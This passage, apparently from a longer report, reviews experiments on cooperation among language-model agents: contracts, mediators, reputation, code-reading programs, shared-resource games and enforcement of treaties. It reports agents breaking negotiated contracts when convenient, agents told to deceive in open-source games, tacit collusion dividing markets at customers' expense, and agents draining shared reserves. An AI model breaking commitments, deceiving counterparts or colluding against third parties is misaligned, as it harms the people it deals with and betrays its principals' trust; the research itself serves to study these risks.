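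*A contract with side payments* changes the payoffs directly. Suppose a hospital that defects alone must pay the other 1.5.

| First hospital | Second hospital | First hospital's payoff without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 3 | 1.5 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 1.5 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 |

The first hospital now does better by cooperating whatever the second does. It gets 2 instead of 1.5 if the second cooperates, and 1.5 instead of 1 if the second defects. For a payment of *p*, cooperating is better in the first case if 2 > 3 − *p* and in the second if *p* > 1. Both conditions hold for any payment above 1, and if both hospitals cooperate, neither has to pay.

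Both hospitals have to accept the contract before it takes effect. The economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that players who can only commit to payments unilaterally will not cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Which of them work on language models?

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among selfish players. They also note that universal defection remains stable under each mechanism. Their theorem therefore can't be used to predict what real agents will do.

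To find out, they tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told every model to maximise its own points, and gave the actions neutral labels so that the models couldn't simply recognise a famous game by name. The models played the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above and three other games:

- In the public goods game, three players choose whether to contribute to a pot. The pot grows by half and everyone gets an equal share, including those who gave nothing.
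- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets its own price plus 2, and the other gets that same price minus 2.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

The researchers ran every possible match-up three times, except in the reputation games, where partners changed at random. Each model made 8,586 decisions. For mediators and contracts, every player proposed a design and then voted for all the designs it approved of. The winning contract applied only if every player signed it, and any player could ignore the winning mediator.

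The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% the payoff when everyone cooperates. Tewolde and colleagues tested two versions of reputation, one with only the partner's own record and one that also included the records of the partner's earlier partners.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
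|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, own record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | not tested |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | not tested |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, the five newer models defected almost all the time, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, cooperated about half the time in most games and earned the least.

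Contracts and mediators worked best on average, with only small differences between them except in the public goods game, where contracts did far better. In the trust game, simply repeating the game worked better than either. Contracts led partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator. GPT-4o sometimes worked out which action was best, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

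Cooperation fell from 59% to 32% when partners changed every round, even though each player could see its partner's record. This matters for federations because an agent in a large one will often deal with strangers. The fuller record made things worse, although in theory it lets an agent tell a cheat from someone who punished a cheat. Models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. In the prisoner's dilemma, reputation tended to work better when the record was shorter, so the models may have handled long histories badly. A short, clear rating might therefore work better for a federation than a complete log, but Tewolde and colleagues did not test ratings.

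A treaty is probably more reliable between agents that deal with each other repeatedly. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested four other recent models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and confirmed a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

The final column of the table comes from a simulation of selection for payoff. The population started with equal shares of the six models, and over 1,000 steps the models that earned more gained share from those that earned less, as if owners were switching to the better performers. Without a mechanism, selection eliminated the more cooperative models and almost all the remaining cooperation. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it pushed cooperation to nearly 100%. This suggests that competition between models need not destroy cooperation where the rules reward it.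 But selection also removed the models that misplayed, and a real federation usually can't choose which models its members run, so the averages before selection are a better guide for a mixed membership.

The models were fairly good at writing contracts. Their proposals made cooperation a best choice regardless of what the others did 94% of the time in the public goods game and 81% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was harder because its two players have different roles, and most models succeeded only 50% to 67% of the time. Since the players voted on the proposals, one good proposal was often enough for the whole group.

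However, the gains were uneven. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of the full-cooperation payoff on average, while GPT-4o earned 45%. A player can exceed 100% only at another's expense. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected, although its results varied so much that the true average could be well above or below that. A hospital whose agent negotiates badly could end up worse off under a treaty that binds everyone than with no treaty.

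### Broken and incomplete contracts

*CoopEval* tests whether agents can design and accept good commitments, but not whether they keep them. The researchers' software added the side payments to the scores, so no player could refuse to pay, and the mediator always followed its published rule. Real payments are less certain, and if the hospitals could collect only half the time, the payment a defector owes would have to be above 2 instead of above 1.

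*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) had agents negotiate contracts in ordinary language and carry them out over time. The agents often broke these contracts when it was convenient. Prompts that prohibited violations, or gave the agents a reason to care about future dealings, reduced violations, but often at a substantial loss of value. The paper concludes that contracts between agents will probably need real institutional incentives behind them, because owners may otherwise encourage their agents to break them for profit.

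The agents in that study also negotiated poorly. They got less value from their contracts than a simple program that conceded by a fixed heuristic. They left out contingencies such as "unless the delivery is late", which they could have written in ordinary language.

Negotiation is harder when the parties are unequal. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) gave agents a bargaining task and several forms of contract, from formal to natural language, and found that they performed poorly in asymmetric settings. Most real treaties are between unequal parties. If one of the three hospitals is twice the size of the others, an equal limit of 300 boxes is hard to justify, even though it is simple to write.

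Even good negotiators can't foresee everything. The hospitals' treaty doesn't cover what happens if the supplier's factory burns down, or if an agent stays within its limit for dressings but buys up all the surgical tape. *Law Informs Code* points out that complete contracts are practically impossible even between humans, but that contracts are still useful commitment devices. When a treaty has a gap, the agents should by default refer the case to the hospitals, because an agent that filled the gap itself would probably favour its owner. If the hospitals disagree, the arbitrator should decide.

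A treaty can also help its members at the expense of outsiders. In the traveler's dilemma, "cooperation" means that both sellers keep their prices high, which benefits them and hurts their customers. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support this kind of collusion. Similarly, the three hospitals could use their treaty to divide the supplier's whole output among themselves and shut out a fourth hospital. The treaty therefore also needs a term that lets outsiders object, but the members have little reason to include one unless someone requires it.

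### Agents that read each other's code

A fifth way to make a promise credible needs neither payments nor a mediator. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. In a *program equilibrium*, neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

The simplest example is CliqueBot. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, it cooperates if and only if its opponent's code is byte-for-byte identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and each gets 2 in the hospitals' prisoner's dilemma. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and the switcher gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable even if the players meet only once.

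CliqueBot is brittle, because a single extra space in an otherwise identical opponent's code makes it defect. A more flexible program, DupocBot, looks for a proof of limited length that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each seems to need a proof about the other first. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts this theory into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It also studies programs that get only partial information about their opponents. In its prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation.

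Agents that can read each other's code may still reach an unfair bargain. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a general result that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone, so a lopsided deal can be as stable as an equal one.

In practice, analysing a stranger's program proved very hard. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three finishers in a 2013 tournament of code-reading programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models have made the task easier. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88%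 of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. A 12% error rate may be tolerable when buying a box of dressings, but not for a large purchase.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other and revise them over ten rounds. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. When the researchers simulated selection in the prisoner's dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive agents could take over and remain stable. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the agents told only to maximise their payoff won.

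This is weaker evidence for program equilibrium than it first appears, because the programs examined their opponents' code mostly in the first round and then relied largely on what had happened in earlier rounds. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repeated interaction, which can sustain cooperation without code-reading.

Glass replaced code with plain text. Each of nine strategies was a short document, and Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' documents and decided whether the first player would share a sum of money with the second or keep it all. The most successful strategy shared only with players that would share with it. "Always share" came eighth and "always take" came last. The payoffs favored cooperators, since receiving a share was worth about five times what giving one cost. Plain text suits a treaty better than code does, because managers can read it. But a model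 may misread a cooperative document and punish its owner.

In Glass's tournament, the model applied the same text that the other player read. Companies can't assume this about each other's agents. A hospital could show its partners a cooperative strategy and run a different one, and A2A would not reveal the difference. The hospitals might get around this by agreeing on one small program that checks every order against the treaty, while the rest of each agent stays private. CliqueBot's crude comparison would then be good enough, because all three hospitals would have copied the same file. The supplier could accept only orders that carry the program's signature, which would also deal with the manager on the phone. A supplier that can sell all 900 boxes either way would lose little by agreeing.

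## What happens when agents compete for a shared resource?

Without a treaty, the three hospitals' agents can each order as many dressings as they like until the supplier runs out. The supplier's stock is then a common-pool resource, meaning that anyone with access can draw on it and each use leaves less for the others. Water and computing credit can work the same way. An agent that takes more than its share gets the whole benefit, while the others bear most of the resulting shortage.

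### The commons game

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, turn this problem into a game. Ten players share a pool of 100 units, and each takes between 0 and 10. The game then triples whatever is left and divides it equally among all ten. A player who takes *x* gets

*x* + 3 × (100 − total taken) / 10.

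A player that takes one more unit gains 1 but loses 0.3 from its share of the remainder, for a net gain of 0.7. The other nine players also lose 0.3 each, 2.7 in total, so the group is 2 units worse off.

| Players who take 10 (the rest take 0) | Each taker gets | Each of the rest gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30 | 300 |
| One | 37 | 27 | 280 |
| Five | 25 | 15 | 200 |
| Nine | 13 | 3 | 120 |
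| All ten | 10 | – | 100 |

A player ends up 7 better off by taking 10 than by taking nothing, whatever the others do. If everyone takes 10, each gets 10 when each could have had 30.

Kumar and colleagues tested 41 models with freely downloadable weights, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Only 0.5% of play in the commons game came near the group's best outcome. In another game, where nobody gains by slacking while the rest make a full effort, the figure was 64%. The models were much better at reaching a good group outcome when it didn't conflict with their own payoffs. But the commons game sets a demanding standard, since the best outcome requires everyone to take nothing, and a group can miss it while still showing some restraint.

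### Fishing from a shared lake

Fish stocks and groundwater replenish themselves, which gives even a selfish user a reason to hold back. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) models this in GovSim, a simulation that much of the later work builds on. Five agents, all copies of the same model, fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit.

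The agents can therefore catch 10 tons each forever. If they catch 12 each, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and in the third month they catch all the remaining fish.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of three equivalent scenarios: the fishery, a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best, but it sustained the resource for the full 12 months in only 53% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47%, and most models never did. Adding one newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit cut GPT-4o's rate to 33%.

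The agents did much better with a prompt based on universalisation, the moral idea of asking what would happen if everyone acted as you do. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the prompt included the sustainable limit and a warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than that. This makes it hard to know how much of the improvement came from the moral idea and how much from not having to calculate the limit.

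In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran a harsher version of the fishery with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round to stay in the game. When agents could talk but not make binding laws, the fishery lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5% of runs if the lake could supply more than everyone needed, but in only 20% if the lake's capacity shrank until it could barely feed five agents or could not feed that many.

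### When demand outruns supply

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which agents stop limiting their use of a shared resource. Four copies of one model each managed a small site that produced and used electricity. Each site had 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day and needed 10 kWh at night, so together they were 11 kWh short every night. They could draw this from a shared reserve that held up to 60 kWh and replenished itself fastest when half full.

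An agent could also switch off some of its own demand or contribute its daytime surplus. It could see the level of the reserve but not what the others had taken, and it couldn't send messages. Its prompt contained an instruction to keep its own service going throughout the run and a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's capacity for everyone, but no request to cooperate.

The researchers changed only the speed of replenishment. The table shows how far below its most productive level the reserve was, on average, over 24 rounds.

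| Peak replenishment per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh (equal to demand) | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% |

In the scarcest condition, the reserve ran practically empty in 29 of 30 runs. This hurt the agents later on, since at least 93% of the electricity they had to take from the grid as a costly fallback came in the second half of the run. Yet peak replenishment was only 1.83 kWh short of demand, less than 5% of what the four sites used each night. Cutting demand by that much while the reserve was still half full would have kept it roughly stable.

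Selfishness alone doesn't explain this result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what purely self-interested players would do, depending on how much they valued later rounds. Players who value each round at 95% of the one before preserve the reserve because they will need it themselves, while players who value it at 90% drain it about as badly as the models did. The difference compounds, so the patient players value electricity ten rounds away at 60% of its present value and the impatient ones at 35%.

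The agents behaved *as if* they were impatient, but poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve replenishes could produce the same pattern. With extra reasoning, Gemini's shortfall in the scarcest condition fell from 46% to 10%, while the other two models showed no clear change. A simple preference for the present would not easily explain why more reasoning removed most of the shortfall in only one model.

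### Agents that pay whatever the risk

Other agents seem almost too cooperative. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 games in which six players each start with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared fund. If the fund reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with a known probability.

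If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 and keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 unless the catastrophe happens, which averages out to 36 at a 10% risk and 4 at a 90% risk. The group should therefore pay only when the risk is above 50%.

Four of the five models paid roughly 20 at every risk above zero. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero, even though the money could not benefit anyone. Grok 4.20 kept contributing long after the fund was safe, and put in nearly everything it had. Qwen3-235B typically paid 2 per round for nine rounds and then stopped, so its groups almost always fell short of the target by the amount of the last instalment.

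The prompt called the fund a "climate account" and told players that the group "must" reach the target. Replacing this with neutral wording had little effect. Adding that only the player's own final cash mattered had a much larger effect.

| Average paid per player | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
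| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Even with the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing its full share at high risk. When asked separately which choice earned more on average, three of the models mostly answered correctly at both low and high risk, but their contributions hardly changed.

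This suggests a way to reconcile the collective-risk and energy results. In the collective-risk game, the fair share is easy to find because 120 divided by six players and ten rounds is 2, which is also the middle option. A model that tends to split things equally will appear cooperative there. The energy agents had no such number and would have had to work out how fast the reserve replenished and how much the others were likely to draw. If that is right, the same model could contribute its share in one game and drain the reserve in the other, even if it were equally disposed to help the group in both. Nobody has tested this directly, and the two studies used different models.

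Agents that contribute exactly their share also leave no margin for a shortfall. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never missed the target, but five of them with one Qwen3-235B reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, which tended to contribute slightly more than their share, could still reach the target with the same partner.

### Bidding for bandwidth

Prompts had an even larger effect when agents bid for network capacity. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), each agent, based on Gemini Pro, received capacity in proportion to its bid and paid what it had bid. Suppose the whole capacity is worth 2 to either of two agents. If both bid selfishly, they end up bidding 0.5 each. Each gets half the capacity, worth 1, and keeps 0.5 after paying. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but keeps 0.9.

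Agents told to maximise only their profit for the current round bid selfishly. Those told to maximise it over several rounds changed their actions slowly, and the outcome depended on how they started. Agents cooperated reliably when a third prompt explained that everyone would save money if they all lowered their bids, and advised them to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. This shows that the agents can follow a good strategy when given one, but not that they would have found it themselves.

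The agents' cooperation reduces the network owner's revenue from 1, when both bid 0.5, to 0.2, when both bid 0.1. The agents use the same capacity either way, so their restraint conserves nothing, and to the owner it looks like collusion.

### Repetition, talk and visibility

In the last section's experiments, repeated dealings made models more cooperative, but the energy agents played 24 rounds together and still drained the reserve. One likely reason is that they didn't know who had taken what, so they couldn't retaliate. Yao and colleagues saw something similar in a second game, in which agents chose how much to buy and the price rose with the total. Agents that could see each other's purchases gradually cut back together. When several agents could see only the total, they behaved erratically, even though the total was all they needed to calculate their own payoffs.

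Cooperation also weakens as a known last round approaches. Yao's agents started buying more in the ninth round of ten and acted purely for themselves in the tenth. A federation avoids this problem when its members expect to stay indefinitely, but the problem remains for a relief agent that serves only six weeks.

Talking helps agents avoid overusing a shared resource, but agreeing to take less is harder when that would leave some without enough. In GovSim, communication reduced overuse by 21%, and most of the conversation was negotiation. Rehm's agents could also talk, but under scarcity their fishery still failed four times out of five.

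Talking may help partly because it settles who does what. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "symmetry trap" that catches similar agents when they can't communicate. Two copies of a model that must pick up different balls both choose the most obvious one and collide. Each then revises its choice in the same way, and they collide again. Calling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help, because the labels don't specify which balls each agent should take. Asking each agent to predict the other's choice helped when they had to pick different balls, but could lead them to different balls when they needed to pick the same one.

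Yuan and colleagues instead had each agent work out from the shared situation whether the task called for splitting up, joining forces or taking turns, and then take the part that matched its role. In GovSim without any conversation, this raised the agents' total catch to 400, compared with 207 when they were asked to predict one another. The method depends on agents reasoning alike, because those with different reasoning styles may arrive at different divisions. For agents with different owners, a published rule about who goes first would be a safer way to get the same result.

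### More agents

Most of these experiments involve a handful of agents. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reached groups of 256 by having models write their strategies in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each described a strategy in words, then turned it into code that played the game. The models were prompted to serve the group for half the strategies and to serve themselves for the other half.

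The researchers then simulated 512 users who tend to copy whichever model and instruction earn more. In the table, 0% welfare is the worst total the group could get and 100% is the best.

| Game | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 4: users who choose "serve the group" | Groups of 64: welfare | Groups of 64: users who choose "serve the group" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
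| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Common-pool resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups partly to chance. If half the users choose to serve the group, a random group of four consists entirely of such users one time in 16, while a random group of 64 almost never does. A group made up entirely of these users does so well that others copy it.

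Larger groups also gave each agent a stronger incentive to be selfish. In the public goods game, the rules double each contribution and divide it among everyone. An agent that contributes 1 unit gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so its net loss almost doubles. In the resource game, one greedy agent takes an extra eighth of the stock in a group of four but only an extra 128th in a group of 64, so its greed hardly affects its own future harvests. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of group size from the effect of a stronger incentive to be selfish. Real resources often combine the two, since one assistant among thousands barely affects a busy service.

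Even strategies written to serve the group sometimes did poorly. In the resource game, groups of 64 made up entirely of such strategies from Gemini achieved only half the possible welfare. The equivalent groups of Claude and GPT strategies did well at every size.

Huynh and colleagues found a seemingly opposite effect when they kept the group at six players but changed the number of agents that could copy one another. When the six players were the whole population, copying favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least, because whoever contributes least in a group earns more than the others in it. With 30 agents mixing at random, copying favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed exactly its share, as long as the risk was moderate or high. So owners comparing their agents with many others may help, even though having many agents draw on the same pool hurts.

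### Stronger models, and too many of the same one

In games where the right action is restraint, stronger models tend to do somewhat better. Only the most capable models ever kept GovSim's resources from running out. Across the six games of Kumar and colleagues, a tenfold increase in model size moved play about 5% or 6% of the way from the selfish outcome towards the best one for the group. Prompting agents to consider what the other players were thinking helped slightly, but asking them to reason step by step made no difference.

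The pattern can reverse when agents need to do different things, such as charge their cars at different times. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents decided each round whether to request a unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. Larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. If the agents had chosen at random, with suitable probabilities, they would have overloaded it in about 26% to 31% of rounds.

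That comparison is a little unfair to the models. They scored a point for requesting when there was room and for staying away when there wasn't, with no extra penalty for overload. With three agents and one place, players who care only about their points would each request half the time, which overloads the system in 50% of rounds. The smaller models were close to that rate. Only the larger models did clearly worse than self-interested players would, but their prompts and settings also differed from those of the smaller models, so size may not be the reason.

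*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) gives a better-controlled account of how being stronger can hurt an agent. Eleven agents repeatedly choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Suppose 60% of the weaker agents choose the same side, and each stronger agent detects this and chooses the other side 80% of the time. On average, each weaker agent adds a net 0.2 to the side most weaker agents choose, and each stronger agent adds a net 0.6 to the other. The two sides balance when a quarter of the agents are strong, since 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.25 × 0.6. Above that share, the side most stronger agents choose is on average the more crowded one, so they tend to lose.

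A pilot put Gemini 3.1 Pro agents in competition with agents running the weaker Flash-Lite. A single Pro agent had a small and uncertain advantage, two or three had none, and six did worse than their weaker rivals. A simple rule that ignored the other agents produced the same reversal, so the Pro agents may have done worse because they acted alike, not because they were all outsmarting the same opponents. Giving each agent a private random number did not restore the advantage, because the agents rarely used it.

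How much competition matters probably depends on how scarce the resource is. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, compared simple coin-tossing agents with varied agents that learned from experience. The coin-tossers caused the least overload when the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, and the learners did best when it could serve more. The models were tiny, from the generation of GPT-2, and separate code handled the learning, so the halfway point may not carry over to current agents. Still, when the resource is scarce, adding a little randomness to the software around the agent may help more than using a better model.

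### From games to real resources

The games fit some real resources better than others. Bandwidth and computing time do not grow back like fish, and unused capacity is lost. Heavy use today does not reduce tomorrow's supply, so the main danger is congestion, which the games about crowding capture better than GovSim does. A prepaid pool of computing credit does run down, but it refills when somebody pays. Electricity normally has a price, so heavy users bear at least part of the cost, but the energy agents paid nothing for what they drew.

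Two sales agents competing for the same customer can't exhaust a shared stock, however hard they compete, and the customer usually benefits. As in the traveler's dilemma, restraint between the competitors would come at a third party's expense, in this case the customer's.

Kumar and colleagues ran the test closest to a real budget. In more than 17,000 runs, four teams of agents analysed data and wrote a scientific report together, paying for every token from a single account of between $0.50 and $10. If the money ran out, the report stayed unfinished. Models that had taken more in the commons game wrote reports that were less accurate but scored higher for quality. A more consistent predictor was a game in which players take from a shared pool to improve their own work, leaving less for the other team. Models that took more in that game wrote less accurate, lower-quality and less complete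 reports. These are correlations across models, and the teams all had the same goal, unlike companies that compete for the same computing credit.

Many of the agents in these games were also small, inexpensive models, often running with little reasoning. Most groups consisted of copies of one model. Real agents have owners who can buy more capacity, complain to the provider or change the instructions when results are poor. Those options might prevent the shared resource from collapsing, or they might help the richest owner take the most.

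There is less evidence from the field than from experiments. Willis and colleagues point to crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk, which AI companies use to collect training data. Competing crawlers sent so much traffic to small code-hosting sites that some went down, as they might under a deliberate attack. The incentives closely match those in the commons game, because each company keeps all the data its crawler collects while the site and its other users bear the harm. But a crawler can follow links without a language model planning its steps, so the episode is better evidence of the companies' incentives than of how their agents would behave.

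Agents also already compete for people's attention, as the Anthropic employees who built tools to sort their agents' requests found. Their employer can set the priorities, but no one can do that for a dozen crawlers visiting a small website. The site's operator may not even be able to tell which company runs each crawler. Standards that would let automated visitors prove their identity matter here because a site can't limit each company's share without that information.

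## Who can detect and punish a breach?

A website operator who wants to limit how much each company's crawlers take must first find out which company runs each crawler. The operator must then record what the crawlers did, decide whether they broke a rule, impose a penalty and hear any appeal. A single administrator can do all five inside one company, but when several companies are involved, each step may depend on records or systems that somebody else controls.

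Reid and colleagues argue that the shared framework has to enforce limits on the use of a shared resource, rather than rely on goodwill. If one organisation tells its agents to spare the resource, agents without such instructions will quickly out-extract them. In the commons game, players who take all they can always finish ahead of those who hold back, so an owner who compares results has a reason to stop holding back. The GovSim results fit this argument, since a single profit-seeking newcomer made the shared resource more likely to collapse.

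### Who placed the order?

Suppose the treaty lets one hospital order 300 boxes of dressings, and an unfamiliar agent buys 60 more. Before the other hospitals can demand payment, they have to show that the agent acted for that hospital. A delivery address would be a strong clue, but there would be no address if the agent had used up a pool of computing credit instead.

Reid and colleagues want every agent to carry a credential that ties it to a principal and that any counterparty can check. The technical standards are mature, but no widely trusted body issues such credentials. A commercial platform can vouch for its own agents but has no incentive to vouch for agents that people run on their own machines. Nobody can compel those people to get a credential elsewhere.

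Without reliable identities, an agent that cheats can return under a new name. One owner can also run many agents that look independent, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of nearly 90 each. Running 90 agents is not wrong in itself, but a system that counts endorsements or votes by agent would give their owner 90 times the influence of someone with one agent.

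Reid and colleagues suggest allowing at most one root credential per person. That would help with consumers' agents, but companies are harder because one owner can cheaply register several. This is less of a problem for a treaty between hospitals, since nobody can quickly set up a second hospital.

Credentials also have to stop working when a member expels an agent. Current decentralised systems have no reliable way to notify everyone who might check a credential that it is no longer valid. Instead, they use credentials that expire quickly, which suit brief tasks better than agents that run for months.

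### What happened, and was it a breach?

Each organisation keeps its own logs, and nobody may be able to combine them. For example, the hospital's log might show an order for 300 boxes while the supplier's shows 360. Reid and colleagues propose that each participant sign the records of what its own agents did, and that all of them use a shared log that reveals any tampering. A signature stops the hospital from changing its account later, but it doesn't prove the record is true.

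Two signed records can still contradict each other, so it would be better for both agents to confirm the terms before the order takes effect, as Reid and colleagues also recommend. If both sign the same confirmation, neither can easily claim to have agreed to a different number.

Members may not want to reveal every order to competitors. Cryptographic methods can sometimes let an agent prove a claim, such as that it has enough money, without revealing the details. A hospital might use them to prove that its weekly total was within the limit, though the proof would cover only the orders the hospital included.

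Even complete records may not settle who was at fault. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The negotiation takes several days, and the agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal for more than $10,000. The seller has done nothing wrong, and the company can't undo the deal alone, so it has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

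An agreement can prepare for such cases by naming an arbitrator, setting standards of evidence and letting either side cancel a large order within a set period. But these remedies work at human speed, and the supplier may already have shipped the goods.

Delay also harms the accused. Ghoroghi says that whoever checks agents' decisions owes the parties reasons, an appeal and a remedy. But if a supplier wrongly cuts off a hospital, winning an appeal two days later doesn't help patients who needed dressings in the meantime. A sensible default would be for the supplier to keep sending enough for the wards while the arbitrator decides, and to settle the money afterwards.

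### How large must the penalty be?

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, give a condition for deterring a selfish agent:

*pS* ≥ Δπ.

Here Δπ is the gain from breaking the rule, *p* is the chance that evidence of the breach leads to a sanction, and *S* is the expected loss from that sanction. If the two sides are equal, cheating and obeying are equally good choices, so the penalty has to be slightly higher to make obeying better.

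In the commons game, a player gains 0.7 by taking one more unit. If the chance of detection is 35%, the penalty must exceed 0.7 / 0.35 = 2 to deter this. The table shows how this threshold changes with the quality of enforcement.

| Situation | Penalty needed for one unit |
|---|---|
| 70% of breaches lead to a penalty | More than 1 |
| 35% do | More than 2 |
| 35% would, but half of those caught escape under a new identity | More than 4 |
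| 35% do, and honest players face a 10% chance of the same penalty by mistake | More than 2.8 |

Mistakes weaken deterrence because players who obey the rule can still be punished. In the last row, cheating raises the chance of a penalty by only 25 percentage points, from 10% to 35%. With a penalty of 2.8, an honest player would also lose 0.28 on average.

Raising the penalty may be easier than catching more offenders, but it works only if offenders can pay. A player that takes all 10 units gains 7, so with a 35% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 20 to deter it. A lone taker ends up with 37 and can pay that. If all ten players take everything, though, each has only 10. Even if the fine takes all of it, a taker keeps 6.5 on average, while a player that held back would get 3. Everyone therefore keeps taking, even though the official penalty is above 20.

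A deposit of more than 20 from each member would solve this problem. It would also make new identities expensive, because each one would need its own deposit. But small organisations might not be able to afford to join.

The penalty must also matter to whoever controls the agent. As Ghoroghi points out, sanctions work only if agents value what the institution controls. Suspension from a marketplace is a serious threat to a company that makes all its sales there, but not to one that already plans to leave.

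### Warnings and fines in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested sanctions in a Cournot market, an economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, sold the same two products over many rounds. Lin and colleagues had found in 2024 that language models in this setting tend to divide the market, with each firm specialising in one product, even when they can't communicate and aren't told to collude.

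The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, the firms simply maximised profit. In the second, their prompts also contained a ban on collusion. In the third, software monitored the market and imposed penalties.

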